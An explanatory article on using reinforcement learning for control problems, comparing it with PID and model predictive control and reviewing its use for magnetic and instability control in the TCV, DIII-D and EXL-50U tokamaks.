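# Reinforcement learning for control problems too complex for hand-designed controllers, and what it leaves to human operators

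## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and the people who run the machine

Control engineering deals with machines and processes that need constant correction, such as a furnace that must stay at one temperature or an aircraft that must hold its height. Engineers call the machine or process the plant. The controller is the rule or program that turns measurements of the plant into commands for it. For most plants, an engineer writes the controller by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), people instead define a score for good operation, and a training program tries out commands, usually on a simulated plant, and adjusts the controller to raise the score.

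RL is most appealing for plants that are too fast, too strongly coupled or too variable for anyone to write good control rules by hand. Researchers and companies have tried it on fusion experiments, racing drones, cooling plants, a distillation column and combat aircraft. How it changes the work of the people who run the machine depends on what the learned controller replaces, which is sometimes manual control but more often older automation.

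### The feedback loop and the PID controller

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. The driver chooses a setpoint, the target value that the controller tries to hold, such as 100 km/h. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error. The controller uses the error to adjust the throttle, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. Then the sensor measures again. The controller needs no advance information about hills, because when the car slows on a hill, the error grows and the throttle opens.

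The usual rule for getting from error to command is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Hägglund and Guzmán (2024), in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, write its basic form as

$$u(t) = K\left( e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt} \right)$$

where $u$ is the command and $e$ is the error, setpoint minus measurement. The engineer chooses the three numbers $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$. Suppose that $K$ gives two points of throttle for every km/h of error, and that a long hill needs ten points more than the flat. With the first term alone the car settles about 5 km/h too slow, since only a standing error of 5 keeps the extra throttle on. The integral term cures this. It adds up past error and goes on growing until the error is gone. The derivative term looks at how fast the error is changing and so anticipates where it will be in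 a moment. That is harder than it sounds with a noisy sensor, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes that most PID controllers in fact run without the derivative term.

Hägglund and Guzmán, who advocate PID, say it accounts for more than 90% of industrial control solutions and trace its three-term form to Nicolas Minorsky's 1922 design for steering US Navy ships. As evidence for PID, they cite a comparison by Soltesz and Cervin, who tested it against linear controllers of any complexity on 124 stable processes of the kind found in industry, under the same robustness requirement. The more complex controller never cut the accumulated error after a disturbance by more than half. "Almost optimal" seems too strong a description of PID when the error could be cut by as much as half, and the result covers only linear processes, in which doubling the input doubles the response.

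*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most chemical processes run near a steady state, where a linear approximation works well. PID has difficulty with strongly non-linear processes that have no steady state in their required operating range.

Coupling is the other difficulty. A PID loop joins one measurement to one actuator, so someone has to decide which measurement to pair with which actuator. Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and another PID advocate, ranks this pairing as the most important choice in PID control (Skogestad (2026), in *PID is the future of Advanced Control*). When every actuator affects every measurement, the loops disturb one another whatever the pairing. This happens in a tokamak, a fusion device in which many magnet coils act on one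 body of plasma.

Engineers have still extended PID a long way, mostly by stacking loops. In cascade control, a slow controller sends setpoints to a faster one beneath it. Skogestad's example is a distillation column in which a flow loop responds in about 15 seconds, a temperature loop above it in 150 seconds, and a composition loop on top in 25 minutes. He recommends making each loop four to ten times faster than the one above it so that the loops don't interfere with each other, and he concedes that every added layer uses up some of the available time.

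Simple parts can also handle constraints, which are limits that must hold even if performance suffers. Adaptive cruise control can use one controller for speed and another for the distance to the car in front, with a selector that passes on the lower command. Skogestad calls it an academic myth that constraints require anything more complex.

### Gain scheduling and model predictive control

The same push on the throttle accelerates a car more in second gear than in fifth, so one set of PID gains can't suit both. In gain scheduling, the engineer tunes the controller separately for each operating condition and stores the gains in a table, and the controller switches between them as the condition changes. Engineers were already doing this for high-performance aircraft in the early days of adaptive control, around the 1960s.

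Gain scheduling requires more tuning and a measurement that shows which row of the table applies. Gear is easy to measure, but there may be no sensor for slow fouling inside a pipe or an ageing catalyst, so the right row can't be looked up. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this need to know the operating condition as the weakness of gain scheduling. It proposes using RL to retune the controller without that knowledge, though the evidence comes from simulation.

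Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan ahead. At every step a computer plans a series of commands, carries out only the first, measures the result, and plans again. With a map of the road, an MPC cruise control could open the throttle before the hill. MPC does best with coupling and constraints, because it plans for all actuators together and can treat limits as part of the problem. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes the usual arrangement in chemical plants, where an economic optimisation layer sits above MPC, and MPC passes setpoints down to PID controllers that work the valves.

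Model predictive control (MPC) is only as good as its model, and the computer has to finish each plan before the next command is due. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that make MPC difficult: discrete choices, uncertainty that is hard to specify, and highly non-linear models that take too long to optimise. Skogestad adds cost to these difficulties, and observes that after some fifty years the process industry still uses MPC mostly in refineries and large petrochemical plants.

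All of these methods also have to deal with quantities that nobody can measure directly. A car's computer may have no sensor for the slope of the road or the weight in the boot, though both affect what the throttle will do. Engineers then add an estimator, a program that works out the hidden quantity from the history of sensor readings. The classic estimator is the Kalman filter, which is exact when the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian. In other cases the exact calculation is often intractable, so people approximate. RL has the same problem, but its users more often give the controller a run of past measurements, or a memory, and let training find a useful summary.

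### Reinforcement learning as a method of control

RL and control theory are closely related despite their different vocabularies. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by researchers from both fields, traces both to dynamic programming, which finds good decisions by working out the value of each situation they can lead to. Adaptive control, which adjusts a controller while the system it controls is running, dates from the 1960s. RL grew out of work on neural networks in the 1980s, and its founders soon connected it to adaptive control. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward, as RL researchers do, with the sign changed.

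The two fields differ more in how they judge success. Control engineers want a proof of stability because they expect their controller to run a real plant. RL researchers mostly worked with simulators, where a program can fail a million times without doing damage, and they judged methods by benchmark scores.

In RL terms, the state $s_t$ is the condition of the plant at time step $t$: for the car, its speed, gear and the slope it is on. The action $a_t$ is the command, here a throttle position. The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ is a number that scores that moment of operation, and the formula that produces it is the reward function. The policy $\pi$ is the learned mapping from states (in practice, from measurements) to actions, so the policy is the controller. Training looks for the policy with the largest

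$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

which is the total reward over time, averaged over everything that chance may do. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the car's computer acts ten times a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A hill a minute ahead then hardly matters to the score, so the designer's choice of $\gamma$ also settles how far ahead the controller effectively plans.

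A reward for cruise control might be minus the squared speed error, minus some multiple of the squared change in throttle. The multiple sets how jerky a ride is acceptable in exchange for accuracy, and it can't be derived from physics. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment at the ETA Research Factory, a research testbed, and finds that many of the difficulties arise when people turn the task into an RL problem. These include reward weighting, delayed rewards and incomplete measurements. The paper stresses that this is one energy system, and a factory in production would probably add more difficulties.

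Many of the methods in use for control train two neural networks side by side. (A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights.) The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state, which means the total discounted reward that should follow if the actor carries on from there. Vernade and colleagues set out one round of training on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. It goes roughly as follows, with the car put in place of the robot and invented numbers:

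1. The actor picks a throttle position, with some randomness so that new things get tried. The program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a memory of past experience, which holds up to 100,000 such records in the Half-Cheetah case.
2. The program draws a random batch of records, typically 256. Say that in one of them the critic had put the action's value at −20. The reward was in fact −1, and the critic puts the value of what comes next at −15. The better estimate is −1 + 0.99 × (−15), or about −15.9. The critic was too pessimistic, and the program shifts its weights a little to bring −20 closer to −15.9.
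3. For the same states, the program has the actor propose actions and compares the critic's value for each with the average for that state. It then changes the actor's weights so that better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less so.

The simulated Half-Cheetah robot learned to run after about 200,000 steps. The procedure includes no proof of stability and no hard limit. Vernade and colleagues say that safety has to be built into the reward, that the system can still violate it during training, and that the common actor-critic methods need caution because some of their updates can diverge. The Half-Cheetah also began with 100 steps of random actions, which would be unacceptable on a motorway or in a chemical reactor.

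### Training on a simulated plant

Designers mostly train a policy in simulation and then move it to the real plant. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, note that this is typical even for methods called "model-free", because it saves trials and is safer and cheaper. The name can mislead, because somebody still had to build a model of the plant for the simulator, even though the learning algorithm doesn't contain one.

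RL does change when the model is needed. MPC must solve its planning problem at every step while the plant runs. An RL designer can spend days training a policy on a slow, detailed simulator, and running the trained policy then only requires evaluating one formula. In *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a survey that includes the control of particle accelerators, Anzalone (2026) reports policies that respond within microseconds on dedicated hardware. The survey lists fast control loops and repeated tasks for which a fast simulator exists among the conditions that favour RL.

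No simulator matches its plant exactly, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Vernade and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small scale with the Half-Cheetah, although both sides of the gap were simulated. They ran a trained, fixed policy for 200,000 steps and then halved the damping in the joints, as fresh lubricant might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy, though its gait was still right, was sending torques suited to stiffer joints. In a second version, the policy chose joint angles instead, and a classical adaptive controller calculated the torques needed to reach them, adjusting itself as the damping changed. This restored the running, but it required a very small step size and a change to the adaptation rule that gave up its theoretical guarantees. The experiment therefore illustrates how reinforcement learning and classical control can be combined,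 but doesn't prove that the combination is safe.

A common remedy is to randomise the simulator's parameters during training. At the start of each trial run, the program draws a new car weight, engine response and sensor delay from ranges set by the designer. A policy that scores well across these ranges can't depend on any single value being right. Anzalone finds that policies trained over a range of operating conditions degrade more gracefully than classical controllers when the system itself deteriorates. Bloor and colleagues describe related work in process control by McClement and co-workers, who trained an agent on a wide variety of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune controllers for new ones.

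Bloor and colleagues distinguish between a model of the right form with uncertain parameters and a model of the wrong form. Randomising helps only with the first. If the simulator leaves out an effect altogether, such as a throttle that sticks in the cold, no range of weights and delays will prepare the policy for it. Another option is to do most of the training in the simulator and then continue on the real process, which again raises the question of what the plant can tolerate while the policy is still learning.

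### What industry uses

Hand-designed control remains the norm. At a workshop in August 2026, Bauer (2026) stated in *Toward Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry* that "process control runs on PID." For *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) looked for meaningful industrial applications of RL. They see RL becoming a practical tool, especially in the chemical sector, but most of the implementations they found existed only in simulation. Agyei and colleagues also see no industrial adoption of RL as widespread as that of PID and later MPC.

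Skogestad doubts that this will change. He argues that machine learning needs data in which the inputs have varied a great deal, and that a plant that runs steadily doesn't produce such data. The objection is strong against learning from a plant's own records but weaker against learning in a simulator, where the program can vary the inputs freely. Somebody then has to build a good simulator, however, whereas PID has the great convenience of needing hardly any model. RL therefore looks most worthwhile where PID and MPC fall short and a good simulator already exists or is worth building.

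Hägglund and Guzmán recall that in the 1970s and 1980s many academics expected adaptive controllers to replace PID. They write that these controllers turned out to be fragile and hard for people to interact with, and are rare in industry today. Vernade and colleagues are more positive, describing successful uses in robotics, vehicles and power electronics. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different industries.

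### Moving the actuators, choosing the setpoints, writing the objective

A driver without cruise control moves the actuator, pressing the pedal and easing off as the road changes. Cruise control does this for the driver, who still chooses the setpoint. Someone at the car maker did a third job years earlier, writing the objective, which meant deciding how closely to hold the speed, how much fuel use and discomfort to accept, and how close the car could get to the one in front. Reports of a new controller often say that it "took over control" without saying which of these jobs a person was doing before.

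What RL leaves to operators depends on the layer of the control stack where it is used. Bloor and colleagues survey policies that work directly on process variables, where they mostly replace or retune a PID loop that already ran without an operator. They also survey policies that schedule setpoints for the layers below, which people do in some plants. Human-factors researchers grade such divisions of work as levels of automation. At either layer, people still write the objective, and that task becomes larger. Someone tuning a PID loop can adjust it until the response looks right without stating what "right" means. With RL, people must state this in advance in a specification, which consists of a reward function, targets, constraints and stopping conditions.

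The designer who writes the specification and trains the policy is seldom the operator who is responsible for the plant while it runs, often at night and years later. With PID, operators can do some of the designer's work themselves. Hägglund and Guzmán describe how a plant replaces a sensor without stopping production: the operators switch the affected loops to manual, fit the sensor, retune the controller and switch back to automatic, all with the plant's own staff. With MPC, it is hard to put one part of the plant in manual while the rest stays under automatic control, and retuning means updating the model, which often requires outside consultants.

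A neural network probably shifts even more decisions from the operator to the designer. It has no gain that an operator can turn down, because no single weight has a meaning of its own. The operator can change only what the designer made adjustable. If the policy was trained with many different setpoints as one of its inputs, the operator can still choose a new one within that range. If it was trained for a single target, the operator has to go back to the designer for a new one.

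## Shaping a fusion plasma with one neural network

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from the nuclei, away from the walls of its vessel. Physicists run research tokamaks in short discharges, or shots, often of only a second or two. Throughout a shot, the controller has to keep adjusting the strongly coupled magnet coils as the plasma moves. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained one neural network to do this on the centre's Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV).

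### The nested controllers on TCV

Physicists want to set the electric current around the ring, the position of the ring, and the shape of its cross-section. Shape matters because a tall, narrow plasma holds heat better than a round one, but it is also unstable. If it slips slightly upwards, the forces on it push it further up. Unless the controller pushes it back, it can hit the wall within milliseconds. The shot then ends in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that can put heavy loads on the vessel.

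Engineers normally build the controller in layers. Before the shot, they calculate the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma. Separate PID loops, designed not to interfere with one another, then correct the vertical position, the radial position and the plasma current. An outer loop corrects the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so this loop needs an estimator to work out the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements during the shot. If the targets will change during the shot, engineers add gain scheduling. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that such controllers usually work well, but object that each new plasma shape takes a great deal of expertise and design effort.

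Once the plasma was established, the neural network did the work of all these layers. It received 92 readings from magnetic sensors and coils, along with the current target values, and returned a voltage for each of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. Nobody could steer a plasma by hand at that speed, so the network replaced older automation. Any human work it saved was that of the engineers who prepare a shot.

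### From written objectives to a running network

Preparing a controller took three phases. First, a designer wrote the objectives, such as raising the plasma current to a certain level and shaping the plasma to an outline given as 32 points, and combined them into a reward function. The team then trained a policy in a simulator. Finally, they ran the policy on TCV without changing it after training.

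The simulator calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel and finds the plasma shape in which magnetic force balances pressure. It doesn't model how heat and current spread inside the plasma, so Degrave and colleagues represented the inside of the plasma with a few parameters, including its pressure and electrical resistance. For each simulated shot, they chose random values within ranges they had found in past TCV experiments. They withheld these values from the policy, since no sensor on the real machine would supply them. They also simulated sensor noise, delays and errors in the power supplies.

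All this made the simulator slow. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same collaboration, reports that a typical simulation step during training took about two seconds on one processor core. A one-second shot has 10,000 steps, so simulating it once took about five hours. The 2022 team ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, and training generally took one to three days.

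The actor, the network that would run on TCV, also had to be fast. TCV's control cycle lasts 100 microseconds, and signal processing and logging take half of it, which leaves 50 microseconds for the network to calculate its commands. The actor was therefore small, with about 266,000 weights and no memory of earlier measurements. The critic, which is needed only during training, could be larger, with about 718,000 weights. It was also recurrent, meaning it carried information from one time step to the next. A recurrent critic can infer hidden conditions, such as the plasma's resistance, from a series of measurements, so it can guide the actor better. The team also tried critics without memory, and even one with 3.4 million weights did worse than the smaller recurrent one.

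For the third phase, a compiler turned the actor and its table of targets into a single program. A conventional controller started each shot and formed the plasma. At a preset time, called the handover, the network took control of all 19 coils.

### How the reward is built

The reward has to turn errors in amperes, centimetres and other units into one number. Degrave and colleagues first converted each error into a quality between 0 and 1. One of the functions that Tracey and colleagues describe for this can be written as

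$$q(e) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

where $e$ is the error, $g$ is an error that the designer considers good and $b$ is one that the designer considers bad. An error of $g$ or less earns a quality of 1, and an error of $b$ earns 0.1. For the plasma's outline the 2022 values were 0.005 and 0.05, apparently in metres. An outline 5 mm off target then earned full marks, one 2 cm off earned 0.55, and one 5 cm off earned 0.1.

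The next step combines the qualities into one score. If the plasma current has a quality of 0.95 and the outline has only 0.10, their arithmetic mean is 0.525, a middling score for a plasma whose shape is badly wrong. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.95 × 0.10, is about 0.31.

The geometric mean gives training the most reward for improving the worst objective, which matters more than the lower score. A small improvement in the outline raises the geometric mean 9.5 times as much as an equal improvement in the current, because the gain is inversely proportional to the quality already reached. The arithmetic mean would rise by the same amount for either. The team used either a weighted geometric mean or a function called a smooth maximum, which, despite its name, they set to stay close to the lowest quality. They scaled the total so that one second of perfect control would score 100.

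A simulated shot ended at once, with a large negative reward, when it met a termination condition. Some of these conditions were operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. Others were states where the team knew the simulator was inaccurate, and were included to keep the policy where its training was reliable. Degrave and colleagues call this learned-region avoidance, and they also used rewards for it. On TCV, for instance, a power supply can get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller asks for too little voltage. The team made the reward penalize currents near zero, and the trained policy used higher voltages to get through zero quickly.

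These penalties shape the policy during training, but they don't enforce any limits during a real shot. Degrave and colleagues say that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions should have a simpler backup controller or an interlock.

### What the network achieved on TCV

In the first test, a sequence of basic manoeuvres, the network had to raise the plasma current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm, and then divert it. In a diverted plasma, the magnetic boundary crosses itself at an X-point, and exhaust flows from there along "legs" to a part of the wall. The alternative is a limited plasma, whose edge touches a solid surface. Degrave and colleagues considered errors within 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape a reasonable target. Typical errors over the whole test were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm.

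They then trained separate policies for several shapes that interest fusion researchers. The errors in the table are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

| Experiment on TCV | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manoeuvres | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a large international tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
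| Negative triangularity, a D-shape facing the other way | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake, with two X-points close together | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All of these are within the aims. In the snowflake experiment, the network also brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm, though their positions were off by 3.7 cm on average. The shape errors come from a reconstruction after the shot, which typically agrees with camera images only to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres between experiments mean little. Degrave and colleagues judged the network against their own aims, not against TCV's usual controller on matched shots. Their results are therefore strong evidence that one network can control the plasma in a real tokamak, but much weaker evidence that it is more accurate than the old layers.

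The most unusual experiment produced two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. The designers changed the starting condition in the simulator and wrote a reward for keeping both droplets in place while their currents rose, leaving their exact shapes open. The network held both for the full 200 milliseconds planned. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have done this too, but expect that it would have taken a great deal of work on precomputed currents, estimators and tuning. This experiment is the strongest argument for their method, because it required only a few changes to the specification instead of a new controller design.

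Leaving parts of the objective unspecified can produce unexpected results. In one test, the designers specified only the plasma's position and current. The trained policy produced a rounder plasma, one with low elongation, which eliminated the vertical instability and made the plasma easier to hold in place. This was a sensible solution, but a taller plasma retains heat better, so a physicist who wanted one would have needed to specify it.

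The network also let some quantities, including elongation, settle slightly away from their targets. A PID controller's integral term removes this kind of steady-state error, but a network without memory has no equivalent. The system still depended on a conventional controller for start-up, and its targets were fixed when the program was compiled. Degrave and colleagues say future versions could easily take new targets during a shot.

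### Better accuracy and shorter training

Tracey and colleagues worked on reducing the steady-state error, improving accuracy and shortening training. To reduce the steady-state error, they gave the network an extra input, the average error in plasma current since the start of control. This input is similar to the integral term of a PID controller. In simulation, it considerably reduced the steady-state error in the current, though shape errors rose slightly.

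They made the reward stricter to improve accuracy, setting the good error to zero and halving the bad one. An outline 5 mm off target then earned about 0.71 instead of the full reward, so correcting it during training raised the reward. The change cut the average shape error by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 cm, on a simple simulated task in which the controller held a plasma in its existing shape.

The same change failed on the snowflake when the team used it from the start of training. The policy had to discover how to bring in a second X-point, and with the strict reward nearly every attempt scored so badly that the scores barely distinguished better attempts from worse ones. A reward that concentrates on the worst objective worsens this problem, because progress on the other objectives barely changes the score. Training first with the lenient reward and then with the strict one worked, and reduced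 the X-point error by 57%. Designing rewards still took a lot of trial and error, and Tracey and colleagues write that "reward function design is an art".

The team cut training time by changing where simulated shots began. On the sequence of basic manoeuvres, training tended to stall at a score of about 80 out of 100. The policy could hold and move the plasma but not divert it, and the simulator had to run the earlier part of the shot before each new attempt at diverting. The team divided the shot into three pieces and started some simulators at the beginning of each. The policy then reached a score of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

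On the simple holding task, the policy trained with the stricter reward had half the shape error in simulation of a policy trained with the old reward on updated software. On the real tokamak, TCV, its error was larger, at 0.86 cm compared with 0.70 cm. An older policy had an error of 1.21 cm. These were single shots, so chance may have played a part. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy handled this less well.

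For the snowflake configuration, the X-point error on TCV fell from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, a reduction of about 52%, although the paper's text gives 59.7%. The comparison covers only the part of the shot in which the plasma was under control. Just under 0.6 seconds after the handover, vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted. Tracey and colleagues conclude that better scores in simulation will bring little benefit until the simulator matches the machine more closely.

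### Raw magnetic signals on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), from the company Next Step Fusion and partners in San Diego, have since used the method to train policies for a larger machine, the US tokamak DIII-D. As on TCV, the network worked directly from raw magnetic signals and coil currents. It replaced both the program that reconstructs the plasma's shape and the PID controllers for 18 shaping coils, and issued commands 4,000 times a second. A separate vertical controller, running at 20,000 cycles a second, could stay on as a safeguard. In one shot the team switched it off partway through, and the quality of control didn't change.

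The reward was similar in form to TCV's. It scored errors in the outline, the centre of the plasma and the X-point, with zero as the good error and 8 cm as the bad one, then combined the scores using a smooth maximum weighted heavily towards the lowest. With this weighting, the example pair of 0.95 and 0.10 would give a combined score of only 0.11.

The most useful result was that changing the simulated plasmas used in training improved control of the real one. In the first training method, simulated plasmas started at various temperatures and then cooled because the simulator included no extra heating, so the policies trained mostly on low-pressure plasmas. When one of them controlled a strongly heated plasma on DIII-D, it kept the centre in place but commanded about 15% less total coil current, and the outer edge moved towards the wall. For the second method, the team took measured temperature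 and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor for each simulated shot, and held them constant throughout the shot. Policies trained this way kept the outline within 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma.

Errors in the height of the X-point still reached 4 cm. The X-point is sensitive to the current near the plasma's edge, which the team hadn't controlled in training. The error statistics come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 shots with the same target. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* that both improved policies ran on a single experimental day. The results therefore show that the method transfers to another tokamak, but give little evidence of how it would perform over months of changing conditions.

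### PID, LQR and a learned policy on EXL-50U

The missing comparison with conventional control comes from EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with a narrower task, controlling only the plasma's height through the voltage on one set of fast coils. Of 251 recent shots on the machine, 38% ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions.

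They compared the policy with PID and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR, a standard optimal control method, uses a linear model to calculate the feedback gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared command. They tested all the controllers on the same simulated plant, which they had reconstructed from a real shot. They had prepared LQR and the policy on data from a different shot, so the test also showed how well both worked on a plant that didn't match their model. The target height rose by 5 cm, stayed there, and then returned to zero.

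| Controller in simulation | Time to settle | Accumulated error ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral compensation | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy with integral compensation | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The accumulated error multiplies each error by the time elapsed, so a persistent offset adds a lot to it. On this measure, PID did about twice as well as the plain policy. The policy's reward may partly explain the difference. At each step, the reward was the previous distance from the target minus the present one. A policy therefore receives a positive reward for bringing the plasma closer, but zero for holding it still, whether it is in the right place or 3 mm too low.

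Xing and colleagues then added integral compensation, accumulating the past error outside the network and using it as an extra input or as a small correction to the voltage. With this addition, the learned policy had the lowest accumulated error of all. LQR improved even more, from 96.07 to 9.20, so the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The learned policy's margin over PID may partly come from the PID settings. The PID controller in this comparison had an integral time of 5 milliseconds, while the version the team used to reproduce the machine's behaviour had 0.4 milliseconds. A longer integral time weakens the integral term, which would probably hurt PID on this measure.

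On the real machine, the learned policy took over in more than ten shots and kept the plasma stable during the planned periods. For seven of them, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. Typical errors were 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage in every shot, although it had not been rewarded for doing so. Because PID always came first, changes in the plasma during the shot could account for some of the difference. In another part of one of these shots, the policy's tracking became visibly worse while the plasma current was falling. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the growing mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training.

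A companion project, *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler simulator that treats the plasma as a rigid body. This made the simulator fast enough to train a policy for the plasma's current and position in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. The policy ran for up to 650 milliseconds, while PID still handled the fast vertical loop. In a comparison of one shot each, the plasma's average radial offset was 5 mm under the policy and 16 mm under PID, but its current fluctuated more under the policy.

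The reward depended only on the plasma's current and position, and the policy left some of the coils meant to shape the plasma at almost zero current. Guo and colleagues attribute this directly to the training objective. Policies trained on limited plasmas also couldn't fully sustain diverted plasmas, whose shape a rigid model doesn't represent.

### Who specified the objectives, and when

Degrave and colleagues describe their work as a shift towards optimising "objectives specified by an operator", but in their account of the three phases, a designer specifies them. "Designer" fits better if "operator" means the person responsible for the machine during a shot. Someone had to choose the reward components, their good and bad values and the termination conditions before training, which usually took one to three days. The targets and handover time were also fixed before the shot. People in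 the control room could still decide whether to run the program, but a shot was over in a second or two.

The claim is more convincing if "operator" means the physicist who plans the experiment. For the heated plasma, the team received a series of targets based on the shape proposed for ITER and trained a policy to follow them. But physicists could already choose the target shape with the conventional controller. The policy changed the work needed to turn their choice into voltages.

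Some of that work disappeared and some moved elsewhere. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on behalf of the TCV project, Tracey (2023) reported that deployment "mostly just worked", but that stability had required several rounds of reward design and improvements to the simulator. Tracey contrasted tuning control parameters with "reward function engineering", and noted that an engineer can usually see what a PID parameter does, whereas the learned controller is a black box. Building the simulator still required plasma physicists and tokamak engineers.

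On DIII-D, the objective depended even more on the preparation. The designers took the target shape from a moment in an earlier shot. Each policy worked with only one arrangement of the machine's coil connections, which staff may change when they want a different plasma shape.

Because TCV's policy received its targets as inputs, a physicist could in principle change them without retraining it. Tracey and colleagues tested how far the targets could be changed in simulation, using the policy for the basic manoeuvres, which scored 98.5 on its original targets. It scored 97.3 when they moved the plasma's target position down by 2 cm and 84.7 at 10 cm, but only 33.5 at 20 cm, because it no longer diverted the plasma. For a 20 cm move, even training the old policy further seemed to work less well than training a new one from scratch.

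## Avoiding plasma instabilities inside fixed machine limits

A plasma can have the right shape and position and still lose its heat through a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have tested several learned systems on the DIII-D tokamak. These systems adjust the heating, and sometimes the plasma's shape, to prevent tearing instabilities. They operate one level above the magnetic controllers that drive the coils, choosing setpoints such as total heating power, and the tokamak's existing software works out what each heating beam and coil must do.

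### Why the controller has to act before the field tears

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring-shaped plasma on nested surfaces. The safety factor, $q$, is the number of times a line goes round the ring the long way for each time it goes round the short way. Where $q$ is 2, a line closes on itself after two long turns and one short one. Lines there can break and rejoin to form magnetic islands. Heat crosses an island quickly, so the pressure inside it evens out. This removes the part of the plasma's current that the pressure gradient was driving there, which makes the island grow.

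*A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes* (Benjamin, Rea and colleagues, 2025) describes how, after the magnetic field tears, the island rotates with the plasma until drag slows it and it locks in place. It then grows faster, and when chains of islands overlap, the plasma disrupts. The review attributes 18% of disruptions on DIII-D to locked tearing modes. The whole sequence can take about half a second. In one discharge reported in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak* (Seo, Conlin and colleagues), the field tore at 3.25 seconds, the island locked at 3.4 and the plasma disrupted at 3.8.

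Conventional controllers detect the instability only after it has started, and can then aim microwaves at the island to drive a replacement current. But *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein et al., 2025) notes that islands at $q = 2$ are hard to suppress once they appear, and performance suffers in the meantime. ITER's planned operating conditions make this worse, because the $q = 2$ surface lies close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly, so islands lock easily. According to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim et al., 2024), such plasmas often disrupt before suppression works, and even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER.

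Running the plasma at low pressure is safer but produces less fusion power. The stability limit also moves during a discharge, and in some conditions lowering the pressure can trigger the instability. Detailed physics simulations are far too slow to find the limit while the plasma is running.

### A predictor of instability and a reward for pressure

Seo, Conlin and colleagues trained a small neural network on 8,505 past DIII-D discharges to predict the tearing instability. Its inputs are proposed actuator settings and five profiles, which show how density, temperature, rotation, $q$ and pressure vary from the plasma's core to its edge. It predicts the plasma pressure 25 milliseconds later and a "tearability" score between 0 and 1. When one stable and one unstable moment are picked at random, the network gives the unstable one the higher score about nine times in ten.

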